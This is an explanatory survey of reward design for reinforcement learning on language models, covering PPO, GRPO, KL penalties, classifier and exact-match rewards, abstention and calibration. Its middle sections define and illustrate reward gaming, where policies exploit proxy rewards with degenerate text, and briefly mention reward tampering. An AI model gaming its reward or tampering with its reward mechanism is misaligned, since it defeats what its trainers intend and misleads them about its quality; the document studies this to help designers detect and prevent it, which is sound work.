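# Reward design for language tasks in reinforcement learning: summarisation, dialogue, sentiment and classification

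## Rewards, policies and proxies in text generation

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs, instead of giving it worked examples to copy. Training makes outputs that scored highly more likely next time. Researchers have applied the method to text generation since at least 2015, and it is now an ordinary stage in building large language models. Reward design is the work of deciding how to calculate the score. This is nearly trivial in a board game, where the rules determine who won, but no rule determines whether a summary is good or whether a reply helped the person who asked. Whoever runs the training therefore has to choose something a computer can calculate as a substitute for the judgement they want.

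*Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, 2022) explains that in parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, the grammar determines the possible states, the possible actions and the effects of each action, leaving only the reward for the designer to craft. Text generation is much the same.

### A text as a chain of choices

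A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the program draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The symbol π stands for the *policy*, the language model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible text. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes generation in standard reinforcement learning terms, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. A reward could in principle follow every token, but a partial summary is hard to score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that, in practice, usually only the last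 token receives a reward, so a text of several hundred tokens has a single reward, r(x, y).

A *policy-gradient* method converts that number into changes to the model. It samples some replies from the current policy, scores them, and subtracts from each score a baseline, roughly the score one would expect for that prompt. The difference is the *advantage*. The method then adjusts the model so that the tokens of above-average replies become more probable and the tokens of below-average replies less so. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the direction of the adjustment as

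ĝ = average over sampled tokens of [ ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) · Â_t ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, s_t is the text so far, a_t is the next token and Â_t is the estimated advantage. The term with ∇_θ is the change in parameters that raises the log probability of that token fastest.

The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, so it need not be a smooth function or even a formula. It can be a user's click or the output of a program that checks an answer. However, the update carries no information about *why* a text scored well. If a reply of 200 tokens beats the average because of its last sentence, the simplest version of the method makes all 200 tokens more probable. Over many samples, the updates to irrelevant tokens tend to cancel out, since those tokens appear in poor replies about as often as in good ones. But the method still reinforces habits of wording that correlate with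 high scores for a bad reason.

Most work on language models uses one of two refinements of plain policy gradients. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, which makes several passes over each batch of samples. With plain policy gradients, repeated passes can produce steps large enough to damage the policy. PPO divides each token's new probability by its probability at sampling time and clips this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving further in one round doesn't improve the objective. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining reward, which serves as the baseline.

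Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does not use the second network. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and calculates each reply's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Omitting the network saves memory, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, because a reply's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16.

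In GRPO, a trivial difference in reward can affect the update as much as a large one if it is the only difference in the group. Suppose four replies score 2, 5, 5 and 8. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1 would give the same advantages. When every reply in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains that, for problems with a right answer, a group whose samples all succeed or all fail contributes no gradient apart from the penalty described next.

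Pang and colleagues treat the choice of algorithm as separate from whether undesirable text gets high rewards. That seems right as a first approximation, because PPO and GRPO both train the policy to increase whatever reward it is given.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Left to climb freely, a policy may drift into text that no longer resembles language. The usual restraint is a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy departs from a fixed starting model, the *reference model*, written ρ. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on this modified reward:

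R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

If the policy and the reference model give a text the same probability, the logarithm is zero and the text keeps its full reward. If the policy gives the text a higher probability than the reference model does, the reward is reduced. The coefficient β sets how much reward is lost per unit of the logarithm. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the term is called a *KL penalty*. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

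Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue stories in a cheerful tone, adjusting β during training to hold the divergence from the reference model at 10 nats. At that divergence, the policy's texts are, in a geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so the factor per token is only about 1.5.

The penalty for diverging from the reference model is meant to keep the policy's output varied and within the range of texts where the reward is still valid. In the tone task, it was also part of the task definition, because people judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Implementations differ. GRPO puts the divergence into the training loss instead of the reward, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

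The penalised reward has a known best policy. For a given prompt it is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add to one. The proof takes a line. Solve this equation for r, substitute the result into the average of R, and what remains is β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the policy and the formula above. Z does not depend on the policy, and a divergence is never negative, so the average is highest when the two coincide.

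As an example, suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. The reference model writes a dull reply with probability 0.70, a good one with probability 0.25 and a bad one with probability 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 3 respectively, so the reward function overrates the bad reply.

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e³ ≈ 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing these by their sum, 2.38, gives the new probabilities, and the bad reply rises from 0.05 to about 0.42. At β = 0.5, the bad reply's multiplier is e⁶ ≈ 403 and its probability reaches about 0.89.

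| Policy | Dull reply | Good reply | Bad, overrated reply | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

When the reward overrates a text, the text's probability rises exponentially with the error, while its rarity in the reference model lowers that probability only in proportion. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's texts. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect.

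The formula gives the optimal policy, but training may stop before reaching it. In a test with a known reward, the same researchers found a significant gap between their policies and the optimum after two million sampled continuations. Further training closed most of the gap.

*Best-of-n sampling* pursues a reward without training the policy. It draws n replies from the reference model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. With the three replies above and n = 16, it returns the bad one whenever that reply is drawn at least once, which happens about 56% of the time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the procedure as a new policy and examines the formula that earlier work had used for its divergence from the reference model, log n − (n−1)/n. The true divergence can be quite different. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025)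 reports that the formula is an upper bound. For n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats, while the divergence in the three-reply example is about 1.58. The same paper cites a proof that best-of-n approaches the KL-penalised optimum asymptotically. Best-of-n and KL-penalised training therefore optimise a reward in much the same way, but best-of-n has to generate n samples for each request.

### Target, proxy and reward gaming

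The *target* is what the people who set the task want from the text, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy reward* is the computable number that stands in for the target. In the example, the three replies had proxy values of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose their true worth is 0, 1 and 0, since only the second is useful. A policy's average worth is then its probability of writing the second reply. As β falls, this probability goes from 0.25 to 0.31, 0.29 and then 0.08 (third column of the table), while the average proxy reward keeps rising. The stretch in which the proxy still rises while the target falls is called *over-optimisation*.

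*Reward gaming* means raising the proxy reward with text that does not serve the target, such as flattering summaries. Many papers call this "reward hacking". Pang and colleagues avoid that term because it also covers reward tampering, where a system interferes with the mechanism that produces the reward, for instance by running code that changes it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average target value of a policy's texts and J₂(π) for their average proxy reward. The two reward functions form a *hackable pair*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

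J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, at least one change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected target reward. An example is the move from β = 1.5 to β = 0.5 in the table.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Omitting items from a reward is harmless only if their combined value is no greater than that of any single item that remains.

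Language models are policies that choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the target reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Even a proxy that puts every text in the right order can therefore fail. Suppose three replies have target values of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always writes the second reply has a target value of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that writes the third reply a fifth of the time and the first reply otherwise has a target value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 2. This policy gets the higher proxy reward despite its lower target value because the proxy exaggerates the gap between the second and third replies.

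Practically every reward used for text is hackable by this standard, so the label is of limited use to a designer comparing two of them. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It is also symmetric, so it counts texts of high worth and low proxy reward against the proxy, although training is unlikely to find those texts. Even when the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, training is by no means certain to find the damaging policy.

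In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for language models would be the reference model. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the target on what the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower target value than the base policy. In the three-reply example, the correlation is about 0.47, which makes the reward a reasonable proxy. The policy at β = 0.5 is hacking because its target value is 0.08, below the base policy's 0.25. The policy at β = 1 is not hacking, since its target value is 0.29, even though it has already passed the point where target value peaks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It is probably the more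 useful definition in practice, because a team can attempt to check whether the trained model is better than the one it started from.

### The signals available for text

Several signals can stand in for the target. Ziegler and colleagues list earlier work that rewarded translations and summaries for their word overlap with human-written versions. Their own experiments instead used the output of a classifier trained on product reviews and a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between texts to predict how they would score a new one.

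| Signal | What the number measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | How strongly a trained classifier assigns the text to a wanted class, such as "positive" | Texts with class labels, enough to train the classifier |
| Correct label | Whether the policy's answer matches the known one | Examples with known answers, and an answer format that a program can read |
| Overlap with a reference | How many words or word sequences the text shares with a human-written one | At least one human-written text for each training input |
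| Model of human preference | How people would probably rate the text against alternatives | Human comparisons or ratings, often in the tens of thousands, and a reward model |
| Support by a source | How far a source document backs the statements in the text | The source itself, and a *checker*, a model that estimates whether it supports a given sentence |
| User signal | What users did in response, such as a thumbs-up or a further message | A deployed system, its logs, and a rule for reading behaviour as satisfaction |
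| Judge with rubric | How far the text meets written criteria, in the estimate of a general language model | The criteria, a capable model, and the computing time to run it on every sample |

The rows overlap in practice, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, drew on several of them. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek-AI gave one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. For general requests it used two reward models. One predicted whether a response was safe and was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", which makes it close to a classifier. The other predicted helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. The company describes it as capturing human preferences, but the preferences came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair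 four times with the order shuffled.

DeepSeek-AI added another reward term for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language, because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese. The term slightly lowered the model's performance in the company's own tests, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people found the result easier to read.

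## Sentiment and style: rewarding text by a classifier's score

Of the signals in the table above, a classifier's score is among the easiest to put into use. A sentiment classifier is a network trained on texts that already carry a label, positive or negative. For a new text it computes a number z and converts it into a probability p that the text is positive. Ziegler and colleagues used z itself as the reward. It equals the *log odds* of the positive label:

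r(x, y) = z = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

Log odds are 0 when p is 50%, about 4.6 when p is 99% and about 8 when p is 99.97%. The same method works for any property that people have labelled, such as politeness. For an unwanted property such as toxicity, the designer reverses the sign of the reward.

Using z instead of p makes a real difference. With z as the reward, the formula for the best policy becomes

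π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a story can end with a reunion or a picnic, equally probable under the reference model, and the classifier gives the reunion a 99.97% probability of being positive and the picnic 99.75%. Both endings are plainly happy, but their log odds are about 8 and 6. If the log odds are the reward, the best policy writes the reunion about 7 times as often as the picnic at β = 1, and about 55 times as often at β = 0.5. If the reward is the probability p, the two endings stay almost equally common, though GRPO weakens this protection because it magnifies tiny reward differences within a group. The drawback of p is that it barely rewards improvements to very negative texts. Moving a text from 0.01% to 1% adds less than 0.01 to p, but 4.6 to the log odds.

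Implementations don't always use the log odds. A tutorial in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, uses a classifier with one output for "negative" and one for "positive", and rewards the policy with the positive output alone. The log odds are the difference between the two outputs, so a text that raises both equally earns more reward even though the classifier rates it no more likely to be positive.

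Sentiment became the standard small test of reinforcement learning on text largely because the reward takes little compute and is known exactly. A small language model is enough, a few dozen tokens make a complete sample, and anyone can roughly judge the result by reading the samples. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) compares training methods on several tasks. It used the classifier's score as ground truth for sentiment but needed a language model as judge for the others.

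A known reward can also be used to simulate human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues simulated a labeller who always chose the continuation with the higher classifier score, trained a reward model on those choices, and measured how many choices the model needed. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, training on the reward model raised the classifier's score nearly as much as training on the score directly.

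### Amazon reviews and book excerpts

The same researchers trained a small network as the classifier, using equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon product reviews. The policy was a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, further trained on books. It read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and continued it.

Without a KL penalty, the policy collapsed. The paper prints samples for three excerpts: one about a woman's lasting love, one in which a character rolls her eyes at someone's clothes, and one about a man who may have missed a plane that exploded. After all three, the policy wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average classifier score was about 8, or 99.97% positive.

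The reward causes the repetition across excerpts. If the score depends mostly on the continuation, the continuation that scores highest after one excerpt will score about as high after another. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on that text.

The researchers also tried an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over many possible tokens. The samples became slightly more varied but no more sensible. They contained the words "instantly", "tightly" and "surprisingly" in varying order around the phrase "Love this ride", which looks like part of a product review, and they scored just as well. An entropy bonus rewards any variety, even among nonsense words, whereas the KL penalty discourages words that are improbable in the reference model.

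The researchers then replaced the classifier with human judgement. Labellers read an excerpt with four continuations and chose the most positive and happy one, considering the events described and the moods of the characters and narrator. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, all between continuations from the untrained model, and then used it to train the policy.

Three labellers judged continuations of each of 1,024 excerpts, and the majority decided. They preferred the policy trained on human choices to the untrained model in 88% of cases and to the policy trained on the Amazon classifier in 77%. (The paper's introduction gives 86% for the first comparison, but its results table lists that figure for a different task, vivid description.) It made almost no difference to use 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 or to collect new choices throughout training.

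The 77% should be read with some care, because the company that supplied the training labels also supplied the evaluators. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the result shows the model fits those labellers, not that the labellers captured what the researchers cared about. The labels were also noisy. Two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, against 25% for random choice, while two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. Still, a reward trained on a few thousand of these noisy labels worked better than one from a classifier trained for a slightly different task.

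The second style task used no classifier. Labellers chose the most vividly descriptive continuation, counting only physical details, and 5,000 choices were again enough. For summarisation, the same researchers used 60,000 labels and got much more doubtful results.

### What a review classifier rewards in a story

A product review is positive when its writer judges the product favourably, whereas a passage in a novel is happy when things go well for the characters or the narrator's mood is warm. The vocabulary overlaps, so a classifier trained on reviews is a usable proxy on ordinary prose, but a model trained to raise its score can learn to add favourable judgements to a story where they don't belong.

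The printed samples support this. In one excerpt, a character tells a story about the chairman of a board of supervisors, and the classifier-trained policy continued with "I love that story. You should read it again." Another excerpt ends tensely, with a woman getting to her feet as calmly as she can. The classifier-trained policy had someone announce that they loved the whole room and were going to enjoy it, while the policy trained on human choices made the characters smile at each other.

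The paper prints nine continuations from each policy, three for each of three randomly chosen excerpts. A smile appears in seven of the nine from the policy trained on human choices, two from the classifier-trained policy and none from the untrained model. Nine samples are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that better labels and a working KL penalty removed the nonsense and left a milder form of the same collapse, in which many different stories include a smile. Labellers can't penalise this repetition because they compare four continuations of a single excerpt, and each smile is a good answer in its own context.

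### The sign-flip bug

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. The explanation is confusing at first, because the penalty is itself part of the reward used in training. Writing out the signs helps:

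| Version | What training raises | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | r − β log(π/ρ) | Happy and fluent |
| Whole reward reversed | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| Whole reward reversed, and the penalty reversed once more | −r − β log(π/ρ) | As bad as possible, and fluent |

In the second row, the policy earns reward for departing from the reference model. It earns the most for strings of tokens that are almost impossible in ordinary English, so the text becomes incoherent. In the third row, the two reversals of the penalty cancel, and the policy again loses reward for unnatural text. The paper does not print the faulty code, but only the third row matches the outcome. The best policy for that row is ρ(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y)/β), divided by its sum over all replies. This is the usual formula with the sign of the reward reversed, and nothing in it makes the text less fluent than a correct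 run would.

The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even when their sentiment was positive. Such text therefore received the lowest scores, and reversing the scale gave it the highest. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

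The usual training curves would probably have looked healthy, with the computed reward rising and the divergence from the reference model staying near its goal. The text was also fluent. Detecting the error requires a check that doesn't depend on the faulty reward calculation. In runs that collected labels continuously, the team already had such a check. It regularly showed labellers two continuations from the current policy beside two from the untrained model and recorded which pair won. Under a reversed reward, the policy's share of wins should fall well below half early on, so a rule that halted training when the share fell to, for example, 40% could have stopped the run overnight.

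The researchers suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, just as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt the production line. A simpler precaution is to run one clearly happy and one clearly grim continuation through the complete reward calculation before training, and check that the happy one scores higher. This check is especially useful with a toxicity classifier, because the sign of its score has to be reversed on purpose.

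### Film reviews as a test of training methods

Later researchers mostly used film reviews from IMDb instead. The policy reads the start of a review and has to finish it favourably. This removes much of the mismatch in the book task, because the classifier is trained on the same kind of text that it scores.

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) ran the task with the smallest GPT-2 and a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. As a rough gauge of unnatural writing, they also measured perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under an ordinary GPT-2 model.

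| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

Removing the penalty tripled the gain in sentiment but made the text less natural. In one sample, the prompt is a thoughtful review of Ingmar Bergman's film *Shame*, and the policy trained without the penalty soon writes "I highly recommend these movies!" three times, interspersed with invented ratings out of five.

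Human raters, like the classifier, found the policy trained without a penalty more positive. On average, they scored it about 0.8 points higher for positivity than the policy trained with the penalty, and about 0.3 points lower for coherence. Its repeated recommendations did make the reviews favourable, but the reviews lost coherence and any connection with the film, which the sentiment score does not measure. The damage was much milder than in the book task. Capping the reward at 1 may have helped, since a text scoring near 1 has little more to gain, but the two experiments also differ in classifier, text and length of training.

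Ramamurthy and colleagues also found that training the reward classifier on a tenth of the labels barely lowered the policy's score, from 0.602 to 0.598 as measured by the full classifier. By default, they discounted the final reward by 5% for each token back from the end, so a token forty places back received about 13% of it. When they gave every token full credit, sentiment rose slightly, to 0.651, but perplexity reached 41.0, almost as high as without the KL penalty.

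From 2023, researchers used the task mainly to compare ways of training on pairs of texts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on pairs in which one text is marked as better, without a separate reward model. The paper sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in all. It then plotted the average classifier score against divergence from the reference model. A method does better if it reaches a higher score at the same divergence.

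Several variants of DPO have used the same test. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a better trade-off than DPO's, and *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) and *SparsePO* (2024) include the same kind of plot. The first paper used the same classifier as the original DPO work, while the second used the smaller one from the Hugging Face tutorial, so their scores aren't comparable. The choice matters because the DPO researchers had switched to larger models after finding that the default ones generated poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

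*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) still used this task, testing ways of steering a GPT-2 model on 600 review openings. Best-of-n sampling brought the average probability of positive sentiment to about 71%.

These comparisons are good evidence about optimisers but weak evidence about rewards, because they define the classifier's score as the truth. A method that raises the score efficiently on this plot would move just as efficiently towards "Love this ride" if the classifier scored it higher. *SparsePO* explicitly describes sentiment as "a proxy for preference".

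### Loss of variety

More recent work treats the narrowing of a policy's output as a general effect of training on a reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) attributes it to the aim of the training itself, which concentrates the policy on a region of high reward, and cites studies that found less variety in both wording and meaning. The usual countermeasure is still the KL penalty. (Papers write its coefficient differently. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) multiplies the divergence by 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty, and it's worth checking the convention before copying a paper's settings.)

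The penalty preserves fluency better than variety. If a policy always writes the same continuation, its divergence from the reference model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives that continuation. Ziegler and colleagues allowed a divergence of 10 nats, so a policy could answer a given excerpt with the same words every time, provided the reference model would write them at least once in about 22,000 attempts.

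*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a run of this kind, in which a GPT-2 model learned to rewrite sentences with the opposite sentiment. The reward was the similarity in meaning between the rewrite and one produced by a larger "parent" model, rather than a classifier's score. The average reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there. Divergence from the reference model remained moderate, apart from occasional spikes, but the policy's entropy (how unpredictable its choice of tokens is) fell towards zero. The researchers infer that the policy had found a family of negative rewrites that scored well and kept using it, which would not have been apparent from the reward and divergence alone.

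Measuring variety separately is therefore worthwhile, both across several samples per prompt and across prompts. The software library that Ramamurthy and colleagues released includes simple measures of variety, such as the number of distinct word sequences divided by the total. In the book task, even counting the continuations that mention a smile would have been informative.

A classifier scores one text at a time, so its score can't reward a model for making ten cheerful endings different from each other. *PEER* (2025) trains a model to write emotionally supportive replies, which grew more repetitive late in training. To counter this, it compares each reply with the others sampled in its group and with the conversation so far, and reduces the reward if the reply is too similar to either. The adjustment is designed to avoid penalising short replies unnecessarily, because a brief expression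 of sympathy can resemble many others and still be appropriate.

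## Classification accuracy: rewarding a model for correct labels

In a classification task, the model reads a text and outputs a label from a fixed list, such as the sentiment of a review, the topic of a news story or the intent behind a request to a voice assistant. Current models often write out some reasoning first. If people have already labelled the training texts, the reward can simply compare the two labels:

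r(x, y) = 1 if the label in y matches the known label for x, and 0 otherwise

This *exact-match* reward is harder to game than a classifier's score for generated text. In the book task, the policy could search an enormous space of continuations for one that the classifier overrated. Here a program checks only the label, so a five-label task has five possible outcomes, one of which is correct, and rewording a wrong label doesn't raise the reward.

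Rewarding correct labels can still fail to capture what the designer wants. The reward is the same for every error, gives no credit for expressing uncertainty, does not depend on the model's reasoning, and is only as accurate as the known labels.

### Reinforcement learning or supervised training

Labelled texts also allow ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of the known label directly. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GTA*, compared the two on four datasets with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. GRPO with an exact-match reward was less accurate than supervised training in all twelve comparisons. These are the accuracies for one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (3B), in per cent:

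| Task | Labels | Supervised | GRPO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5 | 60.72 | 58.60 | 61.58 |
| Voice-assistant intents | 18 | 91.96 | 90.82 | 92.47 |
| Emotions in tweets | 6 | 91.35 | 82.50 | 92.45 |
| BBC News topics | 5 | 97.70 | 95.40 | 98.50 |

In the combined method, the model writes a guess, then its reasoning, then a final answer. Supervised training adjusts the guess, and reinforcement learning adjusts the reasoning and final answer. The combined method beat supervised training in every comparison, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

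GRPO's weakness probably comes from having to find the right label by sampling. If the policy gives the right label a probability of 2%, all 16 samples will miss it about 72% of the time, and the text then contributes nothing to the update. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) calls this problem "rollout homogeneity", because with few labels the samples for one text tend to agree. Its method balances the classes first, then discards the groups whose samples all earn the same reward. Without the balancing, training collapsed on MIMIC, a dataset of hospital records.

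Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) got a very different result in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They gave a model a written policy and asked whether some content violated it. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. The two findings are probably compatible. Applying a policy with several steps and exceptions benefits from reasoning, which supervised training on bare labels doesn't teach. Deciding whether a tweet counts as "joy" or "love" depends more on the dataset's conventions, which a large set of labelled examples conveys directly.

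Models also have difficulty with labels missing from the training data. *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection* (2025) reports a test that left a category of intents out of training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.8 on that category after supervised training and 43.1 after GRPO.

### Unequal classes and unequal costs

In a dataset of 900 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, a model that always answers "positive" earns an average reward of 0.90. A model that is right on 85% of each class earns 0.85, even though it identifies 85 of the negative reviews and the first model identifies none.

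*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the per-class accuracies, reverses the order. The first model scores (1.00 + 0)/2 = 0.50 and the second (0.85 + 0.85)/2 = 0.85. To turn this into a reward for single examples, the designer weights each class by the inverse of its size, so that a correct answer receives a reward of about 0.56 on a positive review and 5 on a negative one. The average reward over the 1,000 reviews then equals the balanced accuracy.

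The weights lower the probability above which the model should answer "negative" from 50% under plain accuracy to 10% under the balanced reward, because 0.10 × 5 approximately equals 0.90 × 0.56. Balanced accuracy therefore penalises missing a negative review nine times as heavily as a false alarm. That ratio comes from the composition of the dataset and may be unrelated to the actual harm. A designer who can estimate the harm should use a *cost-sensitive* reward instead. If the penalty is m for a miss and f for a false alarm, the best policy answers "negative" when the probability that the review is negative exceeds f/(f + m).

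GRPO can silently undo both kinds of weighting. All the answers in a group are for the same text, so the class weight multiplies every reward in the group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73 whether the reward for a correct answer is 0.56 or 5. The designer can avoid this by drawing texts from the rare class more often or by leaving out the division.

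F1, a common measure for rare classes, cannot be split into rewards for single examples at all. It combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are right, with *recall*, the share of real cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of real cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. With "negative" as the class to find, the 85% model has 85 real cases found, 135 false alarms and 15 misses, so its F1 is 0.53. Finding one more negative review would add 0.0046, while avoiding one false alarm would add 0.0017, about a third as much. If the model had only 15 false alarms, its F1 would be 0.85, and avoiding one more would add about three quarters as much as finding a missed review. Because the effect of each answer on F1 depends on all the others, no fixed table of rewards can reproduce it. The best threshold also changes, since a policy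 that maximises F1 should label a review negative when the probability exceeds half of the F1 it can reach. A team can instead train on a cost-sensitive reward and choose the costs that give the best F1 on separate data.

### Guessing and abstaining

Suppose the model may also answer "I don't know". If a correct label receives a reward of 1 and any other answer receives 0, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves this for all such binary grading schemes and finds that most popular benchmarks use one.

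If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50%, 3 above 75% and 9 above 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The paper recommends stating the threshold in the prompt, so that one model can learn to follow different thresholds.

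With only two labels, the penalty has to be larger than 1 to affect abstention, because the likelier label always has a probability of at least 50%. GRPO's division is a problem here too, because it returns the threshold to 50% whatever the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 9, and some samples in a group guess while the others abstain. The rewards are 1 and 0 if the guess is right, and −9 and 0 if it is wrong. After the division, the advantages have the same size in both cases.

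Some researchers reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward for "I don't know" adjustable. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and rewards an expression of uncertainty as much as a correct answer. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it answered about 18% of all the questions correctly. Under this reward alone, answering never scores higher than abstaining, so the best policy would be to abstain every time. Something else must have kept the model answering, and a team that copies the reward should watch the abstention rate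 closely.

### Rewarding truthful confidence

A model can also state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a measure that meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts.

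To see why truthful confidence is optimal, suppose the answer is correct with probability p. The average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Subtracting this from the average of c, which is p, leaves

average R = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

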